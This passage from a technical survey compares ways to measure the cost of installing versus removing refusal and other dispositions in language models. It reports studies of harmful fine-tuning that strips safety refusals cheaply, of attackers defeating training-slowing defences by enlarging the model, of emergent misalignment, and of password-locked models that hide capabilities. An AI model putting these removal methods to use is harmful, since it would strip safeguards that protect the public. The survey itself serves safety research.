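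The paper then proves that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model. Making the model k times larger reduces the rescaling factor to its k-th root, so the attacker's computation grows only linearly while the factor shrinks very quickly. The test model was SmolLM2 360M, a small open model whose refusals disappear within 10 steps without such a defence. Undoing a factor of 100,000 required about four times as many parameters, and a factor of 10 million required about ten times as many. In the second case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, including SpecDef.

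This result seriously weakens the case for using steps to measure how firmly a disposition is fixed in a model. Two models can give the same answer to every prompt, yet one may lose its refusals in 10 steps while ordinary fine-tuning never removes them from the other. The difference lies in how the weights encode the behaviour, and an informed attacker can undo it. FLOPs are a better measure in one respect: they increase with model size, so ten steps on a model with ten times the parameters take ten times as many FLOPs. But the number needed for removal still depends on what the attacker knows. For a model protected by SpecDef, it could be unlimited or only ten times higher, depending on whether the attacker knows how the defence works.

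### Relearning time as a ratio

A ratio of two training times has no unit, so it avoids some of these problems. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, proposed one for image classifiers that have to forget a category of images. They call it the Anamnesis Index:

AIN = steps the unlearned model needs to relearn the category ÷ steps a model that never saw the category needs to learn it

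A model has relearned the category when its accuracy comes within a set margin, usually 5% to 10%, of the original model's. The comparison model is first trained from scratch on all the other categories, and the index's denominator counts only the additional steps it then needs to learn the missing one.

A value near 1 means that the unlearned model has no head start, so the forgetting was real. A value well below 1 suggests that much of the information remains. Chundawat and colleagues tested two methods on a standard set of small photographs. Both cut accuracy on the forgotten category to 5% or less, but one scored 0.81 and the other 0.11.

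The index becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. The first method scored 211 and 212 on the same photographs with two other network designs, which Chundawat and colleagues attribute to the comparison model reaching the target almost at once. A score of 1, the ideal, can also be misleading. The second method got it on a set of house-number images even though the model still recognised 89.7% of the category it was supposed to have forgotten. Both this model and the comparison model probably reached the target at the first check, which would give a ratio of 1 whether or not the category had been forgotten.

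For a disposition such as refusal, the equivalent would be the cost of restoring it after an attack divided by the cost of installing it in a model that never had it. In published work on Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples for a repair, and Kim and Kim used 256 on the raw model, which gives a very rough index of about 0.04, measured in examples. The true value could be higher, since fewer than 256 examples might have been enough.

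Rathi and Radford use two ratios that relate costs to pre-training. One is the computation needed to regain the filtered medical knowledge, as a share of pre-training computation. This share fell as models grew, and faster for a model treated with RMU than for models trained on filtered data. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed about one-thirteenth as many tokens to regain the knowledge as the model with the strictest filtering.

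Their other ratio compares the computation used to train the filtered model with the computation an unfiltered model would need to become equally bad at medicine. The largest filtered model had used about 7,000 times as much, which they describe as a 7,000-fold slowdown. Both ratios concern capabilities. The second also relies on a smooth curve linking computation to performance on medical text, and it is unclear whether such a curve exists for a disposition such as refusal.

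### Money

Gradient steps and FLOPs don't measure the work of preparing the data. A cost in money can include both that labour and the computation. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, estimated the two costs separately. After they fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples, it gave harmful answers to 94.9% of test prompts, up from 6.8%.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
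|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | about $180 | about $180 |
| Training | $2.10 | $63.18 |
| Training as a share of the total | 1% | 26% |

Most of the preparation figure is estimated wages for writing prompts. The training figures fit a price of $0.008 per thousand tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo and three passes over the data, although the paper prints the price as $0.080. OpenAI did not yet sell fine-tuning for GPT-4, so Zhan and colleagues assumed it would cost 30 times as much as for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in line with the price difference for generating text.

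A measure based on computation would miss 99% of the cost for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues reported that their attack on the same model cost less than $0.20, but that figure covers only OpenAI's training charge and leaves out what may well have been the largest expense.

The objection to measuring cost in money is that the result depends on market prices as well as on the model. The two columns use the same examples, so the thirtyfold difference in training cost comes entirely from the assumed prices. Wages and hardware prices also change, and automation can make data preparation much cheaper. *GR-SAP* (2026), which generates safety data to keep models safe during fine-tuning, reports that preparing the data for one model takes about 13 minutes on a single H100, a type of AI chip. For removal, *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes fine-tuning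 a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,500 harmful examples in 62 seconds on four H200s, a newer chip. At the $6.50 an hour that Zhan and colleagues assumed for an older chip, the first job would cost about $1.40 and the second about 45 cents.

Data is also reusable, as *GR-SAP* points out about its own. Someone who has paid $180 for a dataset pays only for training when removing a second model's refusals, and anyone who finds a suitable dataset online avoids the $180 entirely. A developer can likewise reuse a good set of safety examples. Monetary estimates should therefore separate the cost of the first model from the cost of each further model, because the ratio of installation cost to removal cost could be very different in each case.

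## Measuring how far the model moves: parameter distance and KL divergence

Examples, gradient steps and dollars measure what goes into a training run. A distance instead compares the model before training with the model after, so chip prices and repeated passes over the data don't count toward it. If two runs start from the same model and reach the same weights, they get the same figure, even if one took 40 steps and the other 300. This makes distance attractive for comparing installation with removal.

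The two main measures, parameter distance for the weights and KL divergence for the output probabilities, can disagree completely.

### Distance and rank

The usual parameter distance is the Euclidean norm of the weight change:

‖new − old‖ = √(sum over all weights of (new weight − old weight)²)

If training shifts each of 8 billion weights by 0.0001, the distance is about 8.9. Shifting a single weight by 8.9 gives the same distance, although the effect on the model could be very different.

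A second measure is the rank of the change to a weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the change acts. A LoRA update with an inner dimension of 16 has a rank of at most 16, while full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can produce a change with a rank as high as 4,096. A low rank would suggest the disposition is a simple adjustment.

Exact rank is of little use for full fine-tuning, because tiny movements in every direction are enough to maximize it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared several training methods and found that all of them produced full-rank changes. It also examined a report that reinforcement learning changes only a few of the weights, and traced this to the use of a low-precision number format, in which many small updates are lost to rounding. With higher precision, the models performed identically, but no weights stayed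 unchanged. Any weight-level measure should therefore be reported with the precision used and, for rank, a cutoff below which a direction doesn't count.

### Why parameter distance cannot show an asymmetry

The parameter distance between two models is the same in both directions. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier invented case starts with weights A, which refuse 30% of harmful requests, and trains them to weights B, which refuse 95%. If an attacker then restores A exactly, removal covers the same distance as installation. This follows from the definition of distance, so if someone reports different distances for installation and removal, the difference must come from something other than the gap between two fixed models.

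One possible explanation is that removal ends at a different point from where installation began. An attacker has no reason to restore A and will probably stop at the first weights, C, that refuse only 30% of requests. C may be much closer to B than A is, particularly if installation also changed the model's tone, formatting and general helpfulness. The difference in distance is real, but part of it reflects these other changes rather than refusal.

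The other possibility is path length, the sum of the distances covered by the individual training steps. Someone who walks three kilometres east and four north has covered seven kilometres but is only five from the start. Training can also take an indirect route, and the route may be less direct for installing a disposition than for removing it, or the reverse. But in plain gradient descent, the length of each step is the learning rate times the size of the gradient, so path length brings back the dependence on training settings that distance was supposed to remove.

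### Moving the weights without changing the outputs

A more basic problem is that parameter distance doesn't reliably track how much a network's outputs change. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a weight *a*, replace any negative result with zero, and multiply by a second weight *b*, with both weights starting at 1. Changing *a* to 10 and *b* to 0.1 moves the weights a distance of about 9 but leaves every output the same, because the two factors cancel. Changing only *b*, from 1 to −1, moves the weights a distance of 2 and reverses the sign of every nonzero output.

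Large networks have many such symmetries. For instance, reordering the units inside a layer changes the weights but not the predictions. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet et al., 2025) uses these symmetries to protect privacy when an image classifier is made to unlearn some of its training data. The method moves the weights away from the original ones while keeping performance on the remaining data nearly constant, which makes it harder to reconstruct the deleted images from the difference between the two models. The output-preserving rescaling that Rosati and colleagues use to slow down training is another such symmetry.

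KL divergence is zero for any change to the weights that leaves the output probabilities the same. Parameter distance is still reasonable for comparing runs that start from the same weights and use the same method, because ordinary fine-tuning hardly moves the weights along a symmetry. The loss is constant in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it. Parameter distance is a poor choice for comparing models from different laboratories, or for judging a defence whose designer could rescale the weights.

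### KL divergence and the cost of refusal

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outputs, the KL divergence is

KL(P || Q) = sum over outputs y of P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. To compare two models, a tester computes the KL divergence for each prompt and averages over a stated set of prompts. The average depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. If a model has changed only on harmful requests and these make up 1% of the prompts, the average is a hundredth of what it would be on harmful requests alone.

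KL is directional, so it can give different costs for installation and removal even between the same two models. In the invented case, suppose that every response is either a refusal or compliance, and that the refusal rate is the same for every request. With the new model as the first argument, KL(new || old), the costs are

installation (30% to 95%): 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.70) ≈ 0.96 nats

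removal (95% to 30%): 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.95) + 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.05) ≈ 1.50 nats

Under KL(new || old), the divergence is over 50% larger for removal than for installation. With the arguments swapped, KL(old || new), it is 1.50 nats for installation and 0.96 for removal. The asymmetry comes from the formula, and the order of the arguments determines which of the two divergences is larger.

KL(new || old) is high when the new model often does something that the old one rarely did. Removal raises compliance from 5% to 70%, a fourteenfold increase, while installation only about triples refusal. The gap widens as the disposition becomes more reliable:

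| Refusal rate after installation | Installation from 30% | Removal back to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.96 nats | 1.50 nats |
| 99% | 1.14 | 2.62 |
| 99.9% | 1.20 | 4.22 |
| 100% | 1.20 | unlimited |

By this measure, removing a thoroughly trained disposition always moves the model further than installing it did, which is the reverse of the common view. This isn't evidence against that view, though, because the arithmetic would be the same for a model that had learned to begin its answers with "Hello".

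There are arguments for each order of the KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) relates the two directions to the two main kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning draws its samples from the target data, while reinforcement learning draws them from the model being trained, which fits KL(new || old). Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful model with the smallest KL(new || old). For refusal, this would be a model that writes only the old model's refusals, in their old proportions, and its KL(new || old) would be ln(1/0.30), or 1.20 nats. Supervised fine-tuning may end up much further away, because the refusals it imitates can be unlike anything the old model would have written. Part of any difference between installation and removal could therefore come from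 developers using reinforcement learning and attackers using supervised fine-tuning.

KL(old || new) was slightly better than KL(new || old) at predicting how much of its earlier training a model forgot, which is the case for using it. The simplest solution is to report both directions and write out the order of the models each time. The common labels "forward" and "reverse" are easier to misread, because their meaning depends on which model an author treats as the target.

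The figures in the table are also minimums. Two models are further apart than their average refusal rates suggest if they word their refusals differently, or if the change is uneven across requests, with some going from almost never refused to almost always refused.

### The reversal threshold

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies KL(new || old) to real models. The paper presents 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and one that favours the company's other goals. An example is whether to halt food production when contamination is still legal but rising. Park asked each model 50 times per dilemma and calculated the smallest divergence that would bring a preference for the cautious option down to an even split. If the model chooses the cautious option with probability p, this reversal threshold is

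KL(½ || p) = −½ × ln(4p(1 − p))

For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold averaged 0.029 nats over the 10 dilemmas in which the model leaned towards caution. The instruction-tuned version leaned towards caution in 19 dilemmas, and its threshold averaged 0.580 nats over 12 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cautious option every time, and Park gives a lower bound of 0.664 nats for the threshold of each.

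The twentyfold increase from base to instruct understates how strongly post-training fixed the preference. The average of 0.580 excludes seven dilemmas in which the instruct model chose the cautious option in all 50 samples. Including these at their lower bound would raise the average to at least 0.61.

The 0.664 figure, however, depends mostly on the sample size, as would the KL figure for removing any disposition that never fails in testing. If p is exactly 1, the formula gives infinity. But p could be below 1 even with 50 cautious answers out of 50, so Park uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, 0.929. With 500 cautious answers out of 500, the same calculation would give 1.75 nats, and with 5,000 out of 5,000 it would give 2.89, even though the model would be the same.

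Park also tried to reverse the preferences by adding business pressure to the prompt, such as an imminent bankruptcy. Among dilemmas in which the model had leaned towards caution, this succeeded in 67% of attempts on the base Llama, 9% on the instruct version, 25% on GPT-5 mini and 2% on Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had identical lower bounds, so the bound could not distinguish a fairly flexible model from a very rigid one. Park changed the prompt rather than the weights, and preferences that are hard to reverse by prompting may still change quickly under fine-tuning.

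### Where in a response the divergence lies

The KL divergence between two models' responses can also be split up by token, which shows where in an answer the models differ. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared each model's base and safety-trained versions, for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, at every token of pre-written harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

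Those first tokens largely determine whether the model refuses. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without safety training. The base model could already continue a refusal once it had started one, so safety training had little to change after the opening words.

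Qi, Panda and colleagues studied removal by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. As with installation, the model diverged most from its earlier self over the first few tokens. The rates alone imply a KL(new || old) of at least 3.3 nats after six steps, over three times the figure for installation in the invented case, so this removal was large in KL even though it took very few gradient steps.

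Adding up the token-level figures doesn't give a direct comparison of installation and removal, because the two sets use different text. For removal, the fine-tuned model wrote the answers itself, so the figures add up to the KL(new || old) of its responses. For installation, a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, and the safety-trained model would almost never have written them. The installation figures are useful for comparing how the two versions would continue a harmful answer, but they don't measure how far installation moved the model.

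Safety training can go deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of preference training on three models and measured how strongly it suppressed unsafe answers at each token. Total suppression was about three times that of standard DPO, and the average between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A comparison of removal costs should report the depth of the change as well as its total size, because two models with the same refusal rate can behave very differently once an answer has started badly.

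### Distance as a predictor

A distance would be more useful if it also predicted how much training is needed, and theory gives some reason to expect that it does. Besides the formula for the best possible method, Rosati and colleagues give a bound for plain gradient descent on smooth losses in general. In this bound, the number of steps grows with the square of the distance to the target weights.

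The clearest experimental result concerns a different distance. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM eBay*, propose a marketplace where people who want a model with a particular writing style can buy one that is already close to it. To test whether closeness saves training, they prepared 12 starting versions of each of three small models, trained each towards a fixed target style with three random seeds, and counted the steps until the loss levelled off. They measured distance between numerical summaries of the texts' styles. Over all three models, the best fit was

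steps = 53 + 978 × (style distance)²

The fit explained 92% of the variation in steps, and between 91% and 94% for each model separately. It predicts about 151 steps for a squared distance of 0.1 and about 542 for a squared distance of 0.5.

This is good evidence that a model needs less training when its outputs already resemble the target. It doesn't show that parameter distance or KL would predict the number of training steps equally well, and writing style is very different from refusal. The formula also can't explain an asymmetry between installation and removal, because style distance is symmetric too. If the formula held in both directions, moving between the same two styles would take the same number of steps either way. Shen and colleagues kept the target fixed and varied only the starting point, so they never tested the reverse direction.

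The practical benefit was also modest. In a separate test with 30 comparisons, buyers who used verified style to help choose a starting model needed an average of 366 steps, 8.5% fewer than the 400 needed by buyers who relied on the sellers' own descriptions.

Parameter distance is a poor predictor of how durable a change is. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made small Llama models forget particular facts, then measured how much of them the models recovered after further training. One method moved the weights of Llama 3.2 3B by 1.5. Another, which sets selected weights to zero, moved them by 192, yet the resulting model recovered about twice as much of the forgotten material as the first.

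Across 30 such models, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that the models that moved further always recovered less. It shrank to −0.10 when Chen and colleagues left out the models made with their own method. A score based on which weights had moved correlated much more strongly with recovery, at −0.78 and −0.74 respectively. This score is higher when the changes are to weights that matter for the forgotten facts and little else. Training on other data barely activates those weights, so it is unlikely to change them back. The score mainly separates methods that edit selected weights from methods that change all the weights slightly, and it is much worse at ranking the latter. It also concerns knowledge, though the same reasoning might apply to a disposition.

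KL divergence has been a better predictor than parameter distance, at least for side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image network on a new task and measured how much of an old task it forgot. KL(old || new) on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In language models, KL explained 71%.

Later papers found a weaker link between KL and the loss of other abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, and a larger KL did not always mean a larger loss. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six runs for each model and task. Even when KL is low, it is therefore still necessary to test directly how much capability a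 modified model has kept.

### Broad and narrow dispositions

Distance might also reveal which kinds of disposition are easy to install. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Training could in principle produce a narrow solution instead, a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise unchanged. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution, in which the model behaves badly across subjects, much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability.

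The norm of the weight change is a natural measure of efficiency. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one that moves the weights less is more efficient. A broad disposition could then require a smaller weight change than a narrow one, even though it affects far more of the model's behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues provide some indirect support for this possibility. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, and no schedule produced clearly better behaviour elsewhere for the same fit to the training data. But changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to search for a narrow solution.

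*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5 on insecure code, reports results on rank that support the same conclusion. Broad misalignment was highest with rank-1 LoRA and fell as the rank rose towards full fine-tuning, while the narrow habit of writing insecure code became more common. Apparently, one direction per matrix was enough for the broad disposition, while the narrow one benefited from more. Rank may not fully explain these results, since LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in other ways.

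There may also be no single general solution whose size could be measured. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that accompanies misaligned answers. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial training were similar, with an average overlap of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions from medical training and insecure code were unrelated, with an overlap of −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it more misaligned. A weight norm measured on one dataset therefore applies only to the misalignment that dataset produces, and the norm for another dataset could be quite different.

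## Measuring cost in bits of information

A prompt can change how a model behaves without any gradient steps or weight changes, so most of the measures so far would put its cost at zero. Measuring in bits puts prompts on the same scale as training, because a prompt, a training set and an adapter (a small trained addition to the weights, such as LoRA produces) can all be stored as files and compared by length. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) similarly uses code length, the number of bits needed to encode text using the model, to score both what a model reads in its context and what it learns by fine-tuning.

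### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. A task T consists of a range of inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring answers. Given a model with weights θ, the conditional complexity of the task at score δ is

C(T_δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ

The weights don't count towards the length, so the program only has to contain what the model lacks. Without θ, a program that solves school mathematics problems would presumably be very long. The difference between the two lengths, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

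Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the definition to restate the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had used to explain LIMA. In the new version, many useful tasks that would otherwise take a very long program take only a short one given a pre-trained model. They answer critics who pointed to slow gains late in training by including the score in the definition, since a good score may take few bits and a slightly better one vastly more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a program of about 150 kilobytes brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled length below which a change counts as superficial, so they report the whole curve of length against score.

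No procedure can compute the shortest program for every task, so researchers search for short programs that work, each of which gives an upper bound on the shortest length. They use three kinds of program. The first stores a compressed training set and fine-tunes the model on it when run. The second stores the weights of a trained adapter, usually at 16 bits per parameter. The third stores a compressed prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The model itself does the compression, using log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which it gives probability p. A token with a probability of one half therefore takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10.

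Suppose the model can encode ordinary text at 1 bit per token. A training set of 100 examples with 300 tokens each then takes 30,000 bits, and a 50-token prompt takes 50. An adapter with a million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million. In the experiments, prompts generally gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, training sets at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

### What post-training does to the length

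Before adaptation, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%.

Most of those bits are the Python script that runs the model, which takes 2,832 bits if the program stores training data and 3,704 if it stores a prompt. That leaves at most about 1,500 bits for anything to do with mathematics. Counting the script can hide an asymmetry between installing and removing a disposition. If installing it took 500 bits of content and removing it took 50, adding a 3,704-bit script to both would shrink the ratio from 10 to 1.12. The theory has the same weakness, since switching to another programming language can change every length by up to a fixed amount. Unless the tester subtracts the script's length, only differences much larger than that length are meaningful.

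Post-training greatly reduces the program length needed for strong performance. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%. For the post-trained version, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had almost no effect, so strong performance required a program roughly 500 times shorter. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data included GSM8K's training data, which could explain part of the reduction.

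The figure of 5 million bits is also far smaller than the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family, which comes to about 180 gigabytes, or 1.4 trillion bits. That data taught the models much besides school mathematics, but the gap shows that the size of a developer's dataset can be a very poor estimate of the minimum information needed to install one behaviour.

### Information absorbed from the training data

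Another measure is how much information a model takes from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, imagine two people with identical copies of a model. Both have the training prompts, but only the sender has the correct answers, or labels. The sender transmits the first label in a code based on the model's current probabilities, and both people train their copies on it. They repeat this for each remaining label. Labels that the model already expects take few bits. By the end, both people have the same trained model, though the sender never transmitted any weights.

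The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = total bits sent − n × test loss

where n is the number of examples and the test loss is the average number of bits that the final model needs for a new label. The subtraction removes whatever stays unpredictable after training.

Suppose four labels take 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits to send, and the final test loss is 1 bit per label. The sender has transmitted 8 bits, and sending four new labels with the final model would take 4 bits, so the EDL, the information the model has absorbed, is 8 − 4 = 4 bits. If the labels were coin flips, each would take 1 bit throughout training and the EDL would be zero, because the training labels don't help predict new ones.

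### Elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to distinguish eliciting an existing ability from teaching a new one. Two hypothetical models might both start with a test loss of 4 bits and end at 1. The first already has the ability, and its loss falls to 1 bit after a single example. The second has to learn it, and its loss stays at 4 bits after two examples, then falls to 2 after the third and 1 after the fourth.

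| Examples | Elicitation: EDL | Per example | Teaching: EDL | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 3 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 10 | 1.25 |

The two models improve by the same amount, but the second absorbs over three times as much information. In elicitation, the EDL per example falls from the start, while in teaching it can rise before it falls.

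A model's score before training can't show which of the two will happen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to two checkpoints of an OLMo model that both scored 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems. The best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. Researchers can also create such a gap on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model.

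The clearest evidence that EDL detects this difference comes from an intervention. Donoway and colleagues, previewing results from a companion paper, report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. *Bits That Count*, probably that companion paper, measured EDL on tasks from arithmetic to instruction following. It found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance, sometimes only a few bits from one example.

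*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reaches a compatible result by counting trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits and 10,000 hold at most 160,000.

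### Bits for a disposition

All of these experiments concern capabilities, but the definitions carry over. For the laboratory in the earlier invented case, the two costs would be

installation = C(refuses at least 95% of harmful requests | weights before safety training)

removal = C(refuses at most 30% of harmful requests | weights after safety training)

with the same limit on lost capability in both. Unlike parameter distance, nothing in the definition forces the two figures to be equal.

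Removing refusal might take fewer bits than installing it because installation adds a conditional rule, to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, whereas removal only brings back behaviour that the model still has. Removal would then resemble elicitation, while installation would be closer to teaching. There is some evidence that the old behaviour survives. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) followed a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through post-training and found that it refused more culturally sensitive questions at each stage, while its accuracy on the ones it did answer went up. Post-training had apparently restricted when the model used its knowledge without erasing it.

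The claim that installation is teaching looks weaker. The base Llama 2 could already continue a refusal that began with an apology, so it had much of what refusal requires before safety training. Installation may then also be largely elicitation, and a one-sentence instruction might bound its cost at a few hundred bits plus the script. If the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for refusal as well as for mathematics, installing and removing refusal should both take few bits, which leaves less room for a large asymmetry between them.

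Nobody appears to have published either measure for both installing and removing a value. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using theirs to assess how much easier a model with public weights makes an unsafe task, but they tested only ordinary language tasks. Ji and colleagues base their theory of resistance to alignment on compression, but they don't measure how many bits it takes to install or remove a value. The closest thing to an installation experiment is probably *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which copied weight matrices from safety-trained models into their unaligned counterparts. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately, and a selected subset of them worked better than the full set. But even a subset of the matrices is a very large file, so this gives only a very loose bound on the bits needed to install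 refusal.

A bias in the EDL formula would affect any comparison between installation and removal. Suppose that each label is either "refuse" or "comply". In the invented case, the model refuses 30% of the time before safety training, so the first refusal takes log₂(1/0.30), or 1.7 bits, to encode. After training, it complies 5% of the time, so the first compliant answer takes 4.3 bits. Removal could therefore take fewer examples than installation and still absorb more bits, for the same reason that KL(new || old) makes it look larger. The bias also affects the size of programs that store training data, because the model being changed compresses that data, but it doesn't affect the nominal size of an adapter.

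As with KL divergence, the result would be diluted if only a small share of the test prompts were harmful. Testing only harmful prompts would solve that, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned to answer harmless ones.

Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer, because models learn an answer's format quickly and this can hide slower learning. Format and answer are hard to separate in a refusal, because the opening apology is both.

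### How loose the bounds are

The main objection to task complexity is that only upper bounds are available. Suppose the shortest known program for installing a disposition has 10,000 bits, and the shortest known one for removing it has 500. This shows that removal needs at most 500 bits, but not that installation needs more, because someone might later find a 400-bit installation program.

Some of the bounds are certainly loose. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed trained LoRA adapters as far as they could while keeping 90% of the benefit of fine-tuning. For a mathematics dataset, the adapter for Qwen2.5-7B needed only 0.41 bits per value, about a fortieth of the usual 16, while the adapter for the closely related Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed 1.03. The cost in bits therefore depends on both the dataset and the model, and even the ranking of datasets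 changed between models.

Their results also add to the doubts about parameter distance. Two ways of compressing the same adapter introduced almost the same error into the weights (0.54 and 0.56, relative to the size of the original adapter), but one kept 3% of the benefit and the other 86%.

EDL has a similar problem. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) found that estimates from this kind of sequential coding are typically several times larger than those from a more efficient scheme. The ratio of installation cost to removal cost would still be accurate if both estimates were too large by the same factor, but nothing guarantees this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining stored data with a few trained parameters. This didn't help, and they could not tell whether their bounds were already tight or the idea was a bad one. The best safeguard is probably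 to search equally hard for short installation and removal programs, using the same types of program for both.

### Dependence on the training algorithm

The training method can change the number of bits needed more than whether a disposition is being installed or removed. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it to only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

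Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised fine-tuning makes the model learn every detail of the example answers, most of which are irrelevant to getting the right answer. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, but all of that information is about whether the answer was correct. Their results cover only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

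If the same holds for dispositions, removing refusal by supervised fine-tuning could appear to take hundreds of times more bits than installing it by reinforcement learning, purely because the methods differ. EDL can't yet correct for this, since Donoway and colleagues define it only for supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning and preference training to future work. Even within supervised fine-tuning, EDL changes with the learning rate. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a feature because some procedures extract information more efficiently than others, but it means that installation and removal need to be measured with the same procedure to be comparable.

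### The cost of finding a short program

Task complexity counts only the finished program, and a short program may take a lot of work to find. The 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues report came from a run with about 90,000 attempts at mathematics problems, and they tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a LessWrong post, gives a smaller example from a language model with 67 million parameters. Changing a single number destroyed the model's ability to predict German, and about four tokens of German text were enough to set that number. The post describes this as cheating in a sense, because finding the right number to change had already used German text that the count leaves out.

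Selection among runs is another hidden cost. Mao and colleagues took an OLMo checkpoint that scored 13.5% on arithmetic and trained it with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct. In one set of 16 runs, the average gain was only 4.5 percentage points, but the best run reached 80%. Picking the best of 16 runs can supply up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and it requires training all 16.

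Task complexity is a better guide to how hard it is to repeat a known change than to how hard it is to discover one. The length of the finished program matters most once somebody has found it, because a 26-byte program is easy to publish and everyone who copies it skips the search. An attacker starting from nothing is limited mainly by how many runs they can carry out.

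## Fixing the budget and measuring attack success: benchmark suites for harmful fine-tuning

The number of runs an attacker can make depends on the attacker, not the model, so a tester can set it in advance. Fixed-budget tests set limits for the whole attack, covering examples, gradient steps and trial runs, then measure how much of the disposition the attack removes. Most benchmark suites for harmful fine-tuning work this way.

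### What a fixed-budget score measures

For a budget B, the score is

S(B) = the highest harmfulness that any tested attack reaches at a cost of at most B, with the required capability intact

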